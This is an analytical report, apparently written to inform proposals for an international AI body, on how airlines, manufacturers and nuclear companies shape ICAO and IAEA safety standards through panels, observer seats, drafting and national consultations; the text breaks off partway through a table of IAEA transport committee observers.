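# Industry influence in ICAO and IAEA standard-setting, and what it implies for an international AI body

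## What are ICAO and IAEA standards, and in what sense are they non-commercial?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are intergovernmental organisations that set safety standards, ICAO for civil aviation and the IAEA for nuclear power and other uses of radiation. Only governments can be members. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, reactor builders and electricity utilities have no vote in either body, but they employ many of the engineers who know how the equipment behaves. Their staff sit in expert groups, travel with national delegations and supply data. "Industry influence" here means the effect of that participation on what the standards require.

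Writers on AI governance have proposed international bodies modelled on ICAO and the IAEA. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), for example, sketched an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards for the most capable AI models, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies whose models such a body would presumably cover.

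### ICAO and the Chicago Convention

Governments founded ICAO through the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944 and in force since April 1947. ICAO now has 193 member states. They meet in an Assembly, where each has one vote, and elect 36 states to three-year terms on the Council, the governing body. The Air Navigation Commission (ANC), a group of nineteen experts, reviews draft standards for the Council. States nominate the commissioners, but ICAO describes them as acting independently of their nominators. The original Convention (United Nations, 1948) provided for a Council of 21 and a Commission of twelve. Amendments have since enlarged both. The foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists the amendments in force by January 2006, and none of them changed the articles on standards.

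ICAO's technical rules are called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) and fill nineteen annexes to the Convention. ICAO says there are over 12,000 of them and that a new one typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. Article 37 commits each state to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules. To that end, it gives ICAO the power to adopt standards on subjects including aircraft airworthiness, crew licensing, air traffic control and accident investigation.

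Under Article 90, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, which today means 24 states. The Council then sends it to all 193 members, who have about three months to register disapproval. The standard takes effect unless a majority (97) disapprove, which ICAO reports has not happened in more than 70 years. It becomes applicable about eight months after adoption, usually in November, and states should follow it from then on. Anyone who wants a different text therefore has to win the change, in practice, before the Council votes, while experts are still drafting and reviewing.

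A Standard binds a member state unless the state opts out, which is easy to do. Under Article 38, a state that finds compliance impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. The state judges this for itself, nothing in the article lets the Council refuse, and ICAO passes the notice on to every other member. Recommended Practices are weaker still. The Council acknowledged in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* that Article 38 creates no duty to notify differences from them. When Panama signed the Convention, it recorded its understanding that the annexes were recommendations and bound nobody. That was one signatory's reading, but the working arrangement is not far from it, since "binding" means something like comply or explain, with compliance as the default.

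Most of the pressure to comply comes from other states. The Council can report an infraction of the Convention to the members and, if the state concerned does nothing about it, to the Assembly. Articles 39 and 40 have greater commercial consequences. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its home authority certified it, the certificate must list the failures, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. A manufacturer that sells worldwide therefore has reason to care about the wording of a standard, even if its own government can opt out.

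### The IAEA and its Statute

The IAEA dates from 1957 and has its own founding treaty, the Statute. Any state can apply to join, and the General Conference, where each member has one vote, decides whether to admit it on the recommendation of the Board of Governors. The Board carries out the agency's functions, and its seats depend on technology as well as geography. Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any listed region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects 22 more.

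The safety standards come in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals, a single document from 2006, lays out ten principles, including that the organisation running a facility has prime responsibility for its safety. Fourteen volumes of Safety Requirements set out what that organisation and its regulator must do, and many more Safety Guides recommend how to do it. In 2019 the IAEA counted about 130 safety standards. According to Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, committees of national representatives and a commission of senior regulators review each draft before the Board approves the Fundamentals and Requirements or the Director General issues the Guides.

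The IAEA's safety standards have narrower legal force than ICAO's standards because Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute limits the operations to which the agency may apply them. They apply to the agency's own operations and to those that use materials, services, equipment or information it has supplied or arranged. They also apply to a joint arrangement between states if the parties ask, and to a state's own nuclear activities if the state asks. Article III.D adds that the agency must respect the sovereign rights of states. A government that accepts the agency's help with a research reactor must therefore follow the standards for that project, but one that buys a power reactor from a commercial supplier, with its own money and no agency involvement, has no duty under the Statute to follow them.

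States can still choose to copy IAEA requirements into national law, as they have with many of them, and some requirements become binding through other agreements. Tonhauser, who headed the section for nuclear and treaty law in the IAEA's legal office, gave the transport rules as an example. The IAEA's regulations on carrying radioactive material are the authoritative text for the dangerous goods rules of ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, and for European agreements on road and rail. When an airline carries radioactive material, it therefore follows an IAEA text that has legal force through ICAO.

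Tonhauser also argued that non-binding instruments sometimes do better than treaties. By 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to a 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources, while only ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 2003 and 2009. The comparison overstates the code's advantage, because states had already had nine years to join the Convention, which dated from 1994, and because a political commitment is easier to make than a legal one. But Tonhauser is probably right that a standard can be important even when its legal force is weak, and a company may have much at stake in a text that no state is obliged to adopt.

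### The contrast with ISO and IEC

ICAO and the IAEA are usually compared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), neither of which is an intergovernmental organisation. ISO's members are national standards bodies, many of them private associations. Each decides which of more than 250 technical committees to join and whether to join as a voting member. The IEC's members are national committees, and it follows the same procedural directives as ISO.

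An ISO standard typically begins when an industry sector tells its national standards body that it wants one, according to *Developing Standards within ISO*, published by ANSI, the American member. The national body takes the request to ISO, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on the proposal over three months. ISO requires a simple majority of the voting members to approve it, and at least five to promise active support and nominate experts. The experts who write the draft come from the industry concerned and from laboratories, consumer associations, universities, environmental groups and government. ANSI notes that they take part as national delegates, so an engineer employed by a company can represent her country on an ISO committee.

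Companies do not necessarily run ISO. The Pacific Institute (2013), a research organisation in California, found that industry was the largest single group in ISO's work on environmental management standards but did not dominate it. The institute instead stressed a regional imbalance, in which Western Europe, with about six percent of the world's population, held almost half of the voting base in ISO's standards work. The finding on industry covers only one field, where environmental groups probably had more reason than usual to take part.

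ISO and IEC standards are voluntary until a law or contract incorporates them. IAEA standards are in much the same position for most purposes, so only ICAO's differ in legal force. At both ICAO and the IAEA, however, governments or officials answerable to them make the final decision. But ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the working groups, task forces and panels that draft its standards as generally composed of experts from states and industry, which is similar to ANSI's description of ISO.

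### Three meanings of "non-commercial"

Somebody who calls ICAO or IAEA standards non-commercial could have any of these claims in mind:

- No company has a vote on the final text.
- Companies do not write the text.
- What the text requires does not follow companies' interests.

The claims about votes, drafting and content each need to be tested separately, because evidence for one does little to support another. The claim about votes can be true even if the other two are false.

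States vote in the ICAO Council and the IAEA Board, and companies do not. Article 50(c) of the Chicago Convention also bars anyone actively associated with an international air service, or financially interested in one, from representing a state on the Council, though it does not cover links to aircraft manufacturers, engine makers or airports. Companies may still have influence through a sympathetic home government. Some governments own the companies themselves. Article 79 of the Convention expressly allows for state-owned airlines, and several governments own nuclear utilities, so the state that votes on a standard can also be the shareholder that pays for it. Both treaties also reserve influence for the states with the largest industries. The ICAO Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to the states "of chief importance in air transport", and the IAEA Board's designated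 seats go to the most advanced nuclear countries.

ICAO's own description of its expert groups casts doubt on the claim that drafting is non-commercial. How much of the text industry experts write, and how much the ANC changes it afterwards, are separate questions. The IAEA's public description is less informative. The agency attributes its standards to experts from its own staff and from member states, but does not say who pays the member states' experts.

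The main dispute is over whether the content of the standards is non-commercial. This is also the hardest claim to test, partly because neither organisation has safety as its only purpose. Article 44 of the Convention gives ICAO the aims of fostering the growth of air transport and preventing "economic waste caused by unreasonable competition", as well as promoting flight safety. The IAEA's Statute commits the agency to increasing the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. A standard that helps the industry grow may therefore serve the purposes for which member states set up the organisation. Companies also often want strict rules themselves, because a crash or a reactor accident hurts the whole industry. For both reasons, the fact that a standard matches an industry's wishes is weak evidence of anything improper.

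### Presence, influence and capture

The worst case is called policy capture. *Preventing Policy Capture*, a 2017 report by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it as public decisions consistently or repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards a specific interest. Another OECD definition is looser and covers any situation in which decisions mainly reflect what a narrow group wants. The 2017 definition requires a pattern, so only the looser one could cover a single bad decision. Applying either definition requires an account of the public interest, and people disagree about that.

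Capture is a stronger claim than industry presence or influence. Presence means that industry people attended the discussions. Influence means that the outcome would have been different without them. Influence can improve a standard, as when an engineer points out that a proposed test would damage the part being tested.

Presence, influence and capture each require different evidence. Attendance lists and membership records show only presence. Showing influence would require a company's proposal, the drafts before and after it, and some reason to think that governments would not have made the same change by themselves. If ten manufacturers' engineers argue for a longer deadline and the deadline moves, the engineers may have caused the change, or three governments may have already decided they could not meet the earlier date. Showing capture requires all of that evidence over a run of decisions,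 plus evidence that the public lost by them. The count should also include the cases that industry lost, because counting only its victories would make almost any active participant look dominant.

Kaur and May (2025), in *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, a background note for an OECD committee, explain why undue influence is hard to prove. One approach is to examine the process for signs such as undisclosed funding, misleading information, or officials who move straight into industry jobs. Such conduct can be documented, but a company may lobby aggressively for a policy that happens to serve the public. The other approach is to examine outcomes, but these have many causes, and usually nobody can observe the policy that would have emerged without the company. Disclosure does not settle the matter either, since open lobbying can still skew a decision and some exchanges, such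 as those over business-sensitive data, need to be confidential. Kaur and May write about competition policy, but the same difficulty applies to safety standards and may be greater there. They suggest that the risk of undue influence may grow with a regulator's reliance on industry expertise, and regulators in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on it heavily.

A claim about ICAO's environment committee shows how the levels can be confused. *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025), by InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, found "a strong case" of policy capture. It reported that industry made up about 31% of delegates at four of the committee's plenary meetings, and that industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to one at the February 2025 meeting. These figures show only that industry was present. The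 14-to-one ratio compares two groups of non-voters and leaves out the governments, and a 31% share means that more than two-thirds of the delegates came from elsewhere. InfluenceMap also points to the match between airline positions and ICAO's climate measures. That is the right kind of evidence for influence, but it does not show what ICAO would have adopted without industry involvement. Better evidence is hard to get because delegates to the committee sign non-disclosure agreements and ICAO does not publish their submissions, so outsiders cannot compare a company's proposal with the text that followed.

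## What can airlines, manufacturers and airports do inside ICAO?

Airlines, manufacturers and airports can propose an ICAO Standard, help draft it, argue for it before the Air Navigation Commission (ANC) and comment on it in writing. They cannot vote when the Council adopts it. Companies mostly take part through international associations, and five of these come up repeatedly:

- The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents airlines.
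- The International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA) represents manufacturers.
- Airports Council International (ACI) represents airports.
- The Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO) represents the organisations that run air traffic control.
- The International Business Aviation Council (IBAC) represents operators of business aircraft.

All five send observers to the ANC. So do the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the International Council of Aircraft Owner and Pilot Associations (IAOPA), according to IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*. These eight bodies and observers from states attend alongside the nineteen commissioners.

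Much of the public detail about what observers do comes from IFATCA, whose liaison officer at the ANC reports to its members each year. IFATCA represents air traffic controllers, not companies, but it has the same observer status as IATA and ICCAIA, so its experience is a fair guide to what they can do. A company can also brief the commissioners directly, as Boeing did in June 2023 on "leading edge technologies and procedures", according to IFATCA's *Report on the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2024).

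### Who may be invited

ICAO publishes a list of 121 organisations that it may invite to suitable meetings. It says it does not officially classify them as "observers", though its guide to large technical meetings uses the phrase "observer status". The list has 29 United Nations bodies, 32 other intergovernmental organisations and 60 non-governmental ones. The table counts each of the 60 non-governmental organisations once, sorted by whose interests or expertise it mainly represents, based on its name and purpose.

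| Type of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 22 | IATA, ICCAIA, ACI, CANSO, IBAC, International Chamber of Commerce |
| Scientific, medical, legal, research and training bodies | 16 | Aerospace Medical Association, Royal Aeronautical Society |
| Unions and occupational associations | 7 | IFALPA, IFATCA, International Transport Workers' Federation |
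| Technical standards bodies | 6 | RTCA, EUROCAE, SAE International, ISO |
| Private flying and air sports | 2 | IAOPA, International Aeronautical Federation |
| Accident victims' groups | 1 | Air Crash Victims' Families' Federation International |
| Hard to place | 6 | Flight Safety Foundation, World Bird Strike Association |

Business groups are the largest category, at 37% of the non-governmental bodies. Adding the technical standards bodies, where companies' engineers do much of the work, would raise that to 47%. Other people would classify some of these bodies differently, but no plausible classification would include many public-interest groups. One organisation represents the families of people killed in crashes, but none is a general passengers' association, a group for people who live near airports or an environmental campaign.

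The list covers organizations that may attend, whether or not they do. It still includes the office of the UN Disaster Relief Co-ordinator, which the UN replaced in the early 1990s. It also omits some participants, such as the environmental groups that attend ICAO's environment committee, CAEP. Commercial interests can also be represented by intergovernmental bodies on the list, such as the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries.

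### From proposal to Standard

A new Standard usually starts when a state, an accident investigation, an ICAO meeting or an industry body raises a problem. Before a panel can work on it, the ANC normally has to approve a job card, a form that sets out the problem, the steps to solve it and a timetable. An observer can argue for a job card but cannot ensure its approval. In 2023 the ANC held back a job card on high-altitude platforms because it found the scope unclear. IFATCA's observer argued that a refusal would delay the panel and asked the commissioners to approve the work in principle, but they declined.

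A proposal on air traffic flow management (holding back or rerouting flights so that controllers do not have to handle more than they safely can) goes next to the Air Traffic Management Operations Panel, one of the expert groups that draft for the ANC. A panel works in meetings and by correspondence until its members reach consensus. *ICAO SARP Development 101* (2016), an article in IFALPA's safety journal *InterPilot*, says this can take years and calls the panel stage the pilots' best opportunity to influence a Standard.

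The panel's draft then goes to the ANC for preliminary review. IFATCA's *Making SARPs* says this review is normally limited to controversial points that need attention before ICAO consults governments. The flow management draft had several. According to IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), the liaison officer and the pilots' observer, neither of whom had a vote, formed a small drafting group with a few commissioners, which ended in "quite extensive amendments" to the text.

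He still objected to part of the result. The new definition replaced "traffic volume" with "traffic demand", and he argued that demand can exceed capacity, which is when flow management is needed. The ANC recorded his objection in its minutes but sent the draft out anyway. In the same session, the Secretariat discovered that nobody had properly consulted the Flight Operations Panel about a separate proposal on radio failure, and it went no further. So the preliminary review can stop a draft, and an observer can get some of the changes he wants to one.

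ICAO next sends the draft to governments and international organisations in a State letter, and they normally have three months to reply. When ICAO (2020) circulated proposals from the Flight Operations Panel, for example, it addressed them to states and "appropriate international organizations". An individual airline is not an addressee and would have to comment through IATA or its own government. IFATCA repeated its objection to the flow management definition at this stage, under the heading "agree with comments". It replied "agree without comments" to all the other letters that proposed changes to SARPs in that reporting year. IFATCA has a seat at the ANC and experts on a dozen panels, and it probably had so little to add in the formal consultation because it had already raised its points there.

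The Secretariat analyses the replies and the ANC settles the final text. InterPilot says this last review gives pilots a very limited chance to influence the text, because a major change would send the proposal through the whole process again. A late objection from IATA or ICCAIA would presumably face the same obstacle. IFATCA's April 2026 account of the flow management draft ends before this review.

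An earlier amendment from the same panel, on the system for tracking and locating aircraft in distress, did complete the process. ICAO (2024) told governments that the amendment would take effect on 22 July 2024 and apply from 28 November.

Industry bodies can also speak at the Council stage, but only Council members vote. CANSO (2020) lists itself as an official observer at both the Council and the ANC. IATA, ICCAIA, IFALPA and IFATCA gave the Council an informal briefing on interference with satellite navigation during IFATCA's 2025–26 reporting year. A company that has lost the argument at ICAO can still try to persuade its own government to file a difference.

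### Seats on the panels

Industry has its strongest formal rights at the panel stage. The 2014 edition of ICAO's panel rules, *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (Doc 7984), let international organisations as well as states nominate full members, who could vote regardless of who had nominated them. Observers and advisers had fewer rights. Members acted in a personal expert capacity, not as delegates of their nominators, and the nominators paid the costs.

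The Council approved a new edition of ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* in November 2023, and ICAO published it in 2024. The details may have changed, but organisations can still nominate panel members. In the foreword, ICAO offers these organisations help with choosing members and "instructing them in their duties".

That phrase fits awkwardly with the rule that panel members act in a personal capacity, and so do the associations' own descriptions of the work. CANSO tells its members that panel work lets them "represent the views of the industry in critical discussions". InterPilot says IFALPA's panel members draw on the federation's policies and positions as well as their own expertise, to make sure they speak for the world's pilots. The rule may give members some freedom to compromise without consulting their organisations, but it does little to separate them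 from the organisations that chose them and paid for their flights.

An outside organisation's nominee can chair a panel, because the members elect the chair from among themselves. IFATCA's nominee chaired the Separation and Airspace Safety Panel, which works on how far apart aircraft must stay. He had planned to step down in 2025, but the ANC's president asked him to continue until May 2026. He was also IFATCA's observer at the ANC, which reviews the panel's drafts. Nothing suggests that he misused either position, and he complained mainly about the workload. But if a controllers' federation can hold both roles, a trade association presumably can too.

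The actual balance of members is harder to establish. ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels* describes the work of 19 panels without naming who sits on them, so the evidence comes largely from organisations announcing their own seats to their members. VAI's *ICAO Flight Ops Panel considers working papers on standards, practices* (2025) reported that the Flight Operations Panel had more than 30 members. These include VAI (Vertical Aviation International), which is the helicopter industry's trade association, and IFATCA.

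On the Airworthiness Panel, which handles the rules for certifying and maintaining aircraft, IAOPA reports work on weight classification and on countries' recognition of each other's maintenance organisations. IFATCA has no seat on that panel. An official of the US Federal Aviation Administration chaired it from 2019 to 2023. These facts are not enough to calculate industry's share of either panel. Even a full membership list would understate that share if some of the states' nominees worked for companies.

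ICAO has published a roster for a different expert group, which advises on its global aviation safety plan. As of November 2024, ICAO (2024) listed 34 participants besides its own secretariat, four of them trade associations (IATA, ICCAIA, ACI and CANSO). IATA had six people on the list, three of them advisers, so counting seats can give a different impression of the group than counting people. The group does not draft Standards, so its make-up is only suggestive.

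The rule on costs affects who can use these rights. IFATCA's panel members are volunteers, and in 2023 one of them was paying for her own travel to every meeting. In its 2026 report, IFATCA said it had suspended its membership of the panel on airport design to afford a member on a working group about wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft. A trade association with a larger budget can avoid such choices. An organisation representing passengers or people who live under flight paths would need to be invited and have enough money to take part.

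### Drafts that industry brings with it

ICAO depends partly on outside work because its own resources are limited. IFATCA's 2024 report summarised an assessment by ICAO's internal oversight office, which found that ICAO's workload had grown while its budget had not increased in 16 years. The head of ICAO's air traffic management section wanted IFATCA's committees to align their work with ICAO's priorities. IFATCA's liaison officer explained that ICAO could then reuse what the committees wrote when it drafted its own provisions.

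Business aviation provides the clearest case of an industry body shaping a text. ICAO credits IBAC, the association of business aircraft operators, with "valuable leadership in delivering the necessary amendments related to business aviation operations" in Part II of Annex 6, which covers the operation of general aviation aeroplanes. IBAC thus had a leading part in preparing rules for the operators it represents, and ICAO cites this as a success. It may well have been one, since IBAC's members knew how their aircraft flew and governments still had to accept the text. But the example contradicts the claim that companies do not write the rules, at least for that part of the Annex.

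ICAO has since made the route official. From 1 January 2024, any state or organisation on the invited list can submit a finished draft through what ICAO calls the direct submission process. This replaces the panel stage and works as follows:

1. The submitter turns existing regulatory material into the format of a Standard and supplies the evidence for it.
2. The ICAO Secretariat checks that the material is mature, in active use, part of at least one state's regulations and suitable for the whole world.
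3. The ANC decides whether to accept the submission.
4. The Secretariat, a panel's experts or both put the draft into final form, and it enters the normal process at preliminary review.

To protect its independence, the Secretariat may contact the submitter during the assessment only for technical clarification, and must tell the ANC when it does. The ANC can refer the draft to a panel at any time. ICAO still consults governments by State letter, and they keep their rights to disapprove and to file differences.

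The requirement that at least one state already regulate this way prevents an association from sending ICAO material that no government has accepted. But it also gives companies a reason to start with the most sympathetic regulator they can find. A national rule could then become a draft for 193 states without going through a panel, where other countries' experts might have proposed something different. The procedure creates this risk, but that is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. ICAO developed the process through a trial run on time-based spacing between aircraft to avoid wake turbulence, and IFATCA's observer thought the trial had gone very well.

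The ANC examined the idea of direct submissions closely, spending three three-hour meetings on it during one session in 2023. Commissioners asked who should be allowed to submit and why the Secretariat, rather than the ANC, should make the first assessment. IFATCA's observer found some of this scrutiny excessive and preferred a looser procedure, pointing out that the ANC and the states could always reject a bad proposal later. But rejecting a finished text takes more effort and expertise than questioning it while a panel is still writing it.

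Industry material also enters ICAO's work through technical specifications. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write detailed performance requirements for aviation equipment, and SAE International writes engineering standards for aircraft parts and systems. An ICAO Standard can set which aircraft must carry a flight recorder and what it must record, while an industry specification covers how the recorder should perform and how to test it. In 2023 ICAO opened a job card for its flight recorder group to amend Annex 6, and the task included "alignment with industry specifications".

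This division of labour is sensible, since a treaty annex would be a poor place to maintain hundreds of test values. It also prevents ICAO from asking manufacturers to build one thing while certification engineers expect another. However, the people who decide those values work in bodies where governments do not have the final vote. ICAO's members can refuse to align a Standard with the specification, but they would need engineers who can explain what is wrong with it.

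### IATA at the 2025 Assembly

The Assembly sets policy and directs ICAO's work, but it does not adopt Standards. The direct submission process stems partly from an Assembly resolution on innovation. IATA took 14 working papers to the September–October 2025 Assembly and afterwards claimed that the outcome aligned strongly with the industry's priorities.

African Pilot's *High expectations for 42nd ICAO Assembly* reported that the priorities of IATA's director general included stronger support for sustainable aviation fuel and CORSIA, ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme. He also asked governments to follow the Chicago Convention's principles instead of creating a patchwork of taxes and passenger rights rules. On safety, he called for timely accident reports, protection of radio frequencies and action against interference with satellite navigation.

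Some of this would probably have succeeded without IATA. IFATCA also backed a paper on satellite navigation interference, and probably no government would have defended the interference. IATA's 14 papers were about 2% of the nearly 700 working and information papers that IFATCA's delegation worked through, but that share doesn't measure IATA's influence, since one good paper can matter more than many routine ones.

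An association can also expect strong alignment with ICAO if its paper asks for something ICAO is already doing, but such a paper changes nothing. The Secretariat complained about these papers before the 2024 Air Navigation Conference. IFATCA reported that, by the Secretariat's count, 75% of the working papers at an earlier conference had presented or requested work already on ICAO's programme.

IATA's demands on taxes and passenger rights are better places to look for influence, because governments had reason to refuse them to protect revenue and voters' interests. But IATA chose the priorities and graded the result itself, and a lobbying organisation has a reason to report success to the members who pay for it.

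### The defence that only states decide

ICAO responds to worries about industry by saying that states remain in charge. ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree* describes a Standard as something that states develop and agree on through ICAO. ICAO also says that direct submissions do not change the roles of the Council, the ANC and the states.

The ANC's record partly supports this defence. Besides refusing the job card and stopping the proposal on radio failure, the commissioners have pushed back against CANSO, a major trade association. When CANSO presented its long-term vision for air traffic management in May 2023, several commissioners worried that it was trying to take over ICAO's own planning role, and the Secretariat shared their concern. This account comes from IFATCA, which is not neutral, since it had refused to sign CANSO's vision and CANSO represents controllers'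 employers. But IFATCA would have had little reason to invent the commissioners' reaction.

The ANC also makes important decisions for reasons with no visible connection to lobbying. For example, it agreed to postpone the start date of rules on operating remotely piloted aircraft from November 2026 to November 2030 because companion rules on air traffic management, collision avoidance and control links were not ready. An observer who didn't know the reason might well have blamed the industry for the delay.

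But the defence addresses only part of what critics ask. States agree on the Standards, but, as ICAO acknowledges, they develop them with industry experts. By the time a draft reaches the governments that will decide on it, those experts may have proposed the work, written part of the text and supplied the specification behind it.

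## What can the nuclear industry do inside the IAEA?

Nuclear companies can help draft IAEA safety standards, comment on them and send observers to most of the committees that review them. Only governments can nominate committee members, whereas trade associations can nominate full members of ICAO's panels. But the IAEA expects each government to consult interested parties at home before it comments on a draft, so a company that persuades its own government may have little need for a committee seat.

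### From proposal to published standard

The IAEA's procedure is called SPESS (Strategies and Processes for the Establishment of IAEA Safety Standards). The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for staff, divides it into fourteen steps. For a text that needs the Board's approval, the minimum times for these steps add up to 31 to 44 months, longer than the two years ICAO gives for a typical Standard.

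| Steps | What happens | Where industry can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | An IAEA technical officer writes a document preparation profile, which justifies the new standard and sets its scope. Other staff review it. | Feedback from users of the existing standard |
| 3–4 | The review committees approve the profile, and then the Commission on Safety Standards (CSS) does. | Observers at committee meetings |
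| 5–6 | The technical officer prepares a draft with help from outside experts. Other staff review it. | Outside experts and borrowed text |
| 7 | The committees approve the draft for consultation. | Observers at committee meetings |
| 8–9 | Member states comment, usually within 120 days, and the technical officer revises the draft. | National consultations and observers' own comments |
| 10–11 | Staff and then the committees check how the revision deals with the comments. | Observers, though the IAEA expects no new points |
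| 12 | The CSS endorses the draft. | Advice to members' governments |
| 13–14 | The Board approves Fundamentals and Requirements, while Guides skip this step and the Director General issues them. The IAEA publishes the text. | Governments on the Board |

Companies probably have their best opportunity to influence a standard during drafting. The technical officer proposes outside experts, including any that committee members have suggested, and IAEA directors approve them. The manual's instructions for this step neither require nor exclude experts from industry, though they refer to a separate policy on involving stakeholders. The officer then meets with the experts one or more times and prepares the text. The draft can include text, figures or tables from other sources if the officer gets permission.

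International organisations that co-sponsor a standard have better access. The technical officer should invite them to every drafting meeting and send them drafts as the work proceeds. But the manual describes potential co-sponsors as UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations, such as ICAO and the World Health Organization, so a trade association would not qualify.

A recent guide on licensing nuclear installations illustrates the later steps. An IAEA (2024) table of committee comments, evidently on an early version, lists each comment, the state that made it, the reason for it and the drafters' response. Belgium asked why the new text had dropped an example from the old guide that mentioned letters and statements made in technical meetings. The drafters replied that such statements might not be enough to show that someone had met a set of regulatory requirements, and they left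 the example out.

The draft then went to member states for comment by 25 May 2025. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an association of companies that move radioactive material, alerted its members in *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*. Companies can also find such drafts on the IAEA's public page, *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*.

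Each government should consult its national stakeholders and send the IAEA a synthesis of their comments. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes the IAEA's drafts, reviews stakeholders' comments and gives feedback to the IAEA through the British committee members, according to ONR's *International Atomic Energy Agency draft documents*. Germany has a similar route, according to *NUSSC-specific drafts for comments*, a page run by GRS, a German organisation for nuclear safety research. GRS asks people to propose concrete wording, mark insertions and deletions, and justify each change. A utility could presumably write an amendment line by line this way, though somebody in the national process would still need to adopt it.

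An observer organisation can also comment in its own name. If its comment conflicts with one from a member state, the technical officer must give precedence to the state. The 2014 edition of ICAO's panel rules had no equivalent, and gave a trade association's nominee the same vote as a state's. The precedence rule limits industry only when no state shares industry's position. If companies in three countries persuade their governments to make the same point, it counts as three states' comments and takes precedence over any conflicting comment from an observer.

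This also makes the IAEA's comment tables less useful as evidence of influence. They link proposed changes to the drafters' decisions, which is much of what an outsider would need to measure influence, but they attribute each proposal to a state. A comment from "Belgium" could have come from the Belgian regulator, a utility or a university. A researcher would also need the submissions to the national consultation.

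Opportunities to change a draft shrink after states have commented. The IAEA expects committee members at the second review to discuss only how earlier comments were handled, and it expects no new technical points when the CSS considers the draft. An IAEA editor called the Standards Specialist can still make late changes, including rewriting or deleting statements likely to harm the agency politically or financially, although the technical officer must report substantial changes to the committees. The transport committee approved the licensing guide in November 2025, according to WNTI's *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved*. None of this establishes that a company's comment changed the guide.

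The procedure may soon change. In May 2025 the CSS approved a long-term plan for the standards that includes a review of the manual (IAEA, 2025). Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator, has since reported an agreement to review the standards every five years. More regular reviews would give everyone more chances to ask for changes, but they would favour organisations with permanent staff to follow the work. A regulator with few staff would probably struggle more than a large trade association.

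### Members who speak for a country

Five Safety Standards Committees review the drafts, covering emergency preparedness (EPReSC), nuclear safety (NUSSC), radiation safety (RASSC), transport (TRANSSC) and waste (WASSC). According to Tonhauser, the IAEA originally limited their membership, and its Director General or a deputy chose members strictly for technical competence. The IAEA later invited every member state to nominate people, so that more states would adhere to the standards. That gave governments more control over who reviewed the drafts, and presumably made technical competence harder to guarantee.

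Under the IAEA's current *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, a state may nominate one senior representative for each committee, and the Deputy Director General in charge of nuclear safety appoints that person. A state that doesn't want to attend regularly can nominate a corresponding member, who receives the papers and can comment in writing. Members should coordinate the input of national stakeholders and "present a national view on the issues under discussion". ICAO's panel members, by contrast, are supposed to act as individual experts.

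The IAEA's rule is probably the more realistic of the two, because it does not require members to act independently of whoever sent them. It also keeps trade associations from sitting as members. But industry influence is harder to see when it forms part of a national position. At ICAO, an outsider who obtains a panel's membership list can at least identify IATA's nominee. An IAEA committee member who supports a longer deadline may be repeating a utility's argument, the regulator's own view or a mixture of both, and the membership list does not show which.

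The terms of reference do not require committee members to work for a regulator. Members must be "senior representatives" in the committee's field. They may bring experts to support them, and the terms set no limit on how many or on who employs them. The state or observer organisation normally pays the costs of attending, though the Deputy Director General can make exceptions.

The rules for the CSS are stricter. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*, CSS members are senior government officials with responsibilities in national regulatory organisations. The Director General appoints them for four years and tries to balance regions and experience. Each member may bring one technical adviser. The chairs of the five committees take part fully in CSS meetings, and the Director General may invite observers from specialised international organisations and relevant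 non-governmental bodies.

On paper, the CSS is a somewhat stronger check on industry than ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, because its members must come from regulators, while ICAO's commissioners sit as independent experts. How well the check works depends on how separate the regulators are from the companies in their own countries, and on whether the CSS is willing to reopen a draft that the committees have approved. Its usual role is to endorse their decision, though it can send a draft back.

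### Which industry bodies have observer seats

The committees admit observers case by case, either permanently or for particular meetings. They have no general list of eligible organisations like ICAO's list of 121, so their membership lists are the best guide to which organisations they admit.

The 2024–2027 list for the Commission on Safety Standards (CSS) names 26 states and no industry observer. CSN, the Spanish nuclear regulator, counts 25 members from 25 countries. The previous term's list, in the IAEA's *CSS Membership*, had no industry observer either. Its six observers came from the European Commission, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, two scientific bodies concerned with radiation and two of the IAEA's own advisory groups. The rules would allow the Director General to invite a trade association, so the absence of one from both lists reflects either a choice by the agency or a lack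 of interest from the industry.

The transport committee is quite different. The IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (2025), dated 4 November, lists members from 62 states and thirteen observer organisations:

| Type of observer | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental bodies | 6 | European Commission, ICAO, International Maritime Organization, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, UN Economic Commission for Europe, Universal Postal Union |
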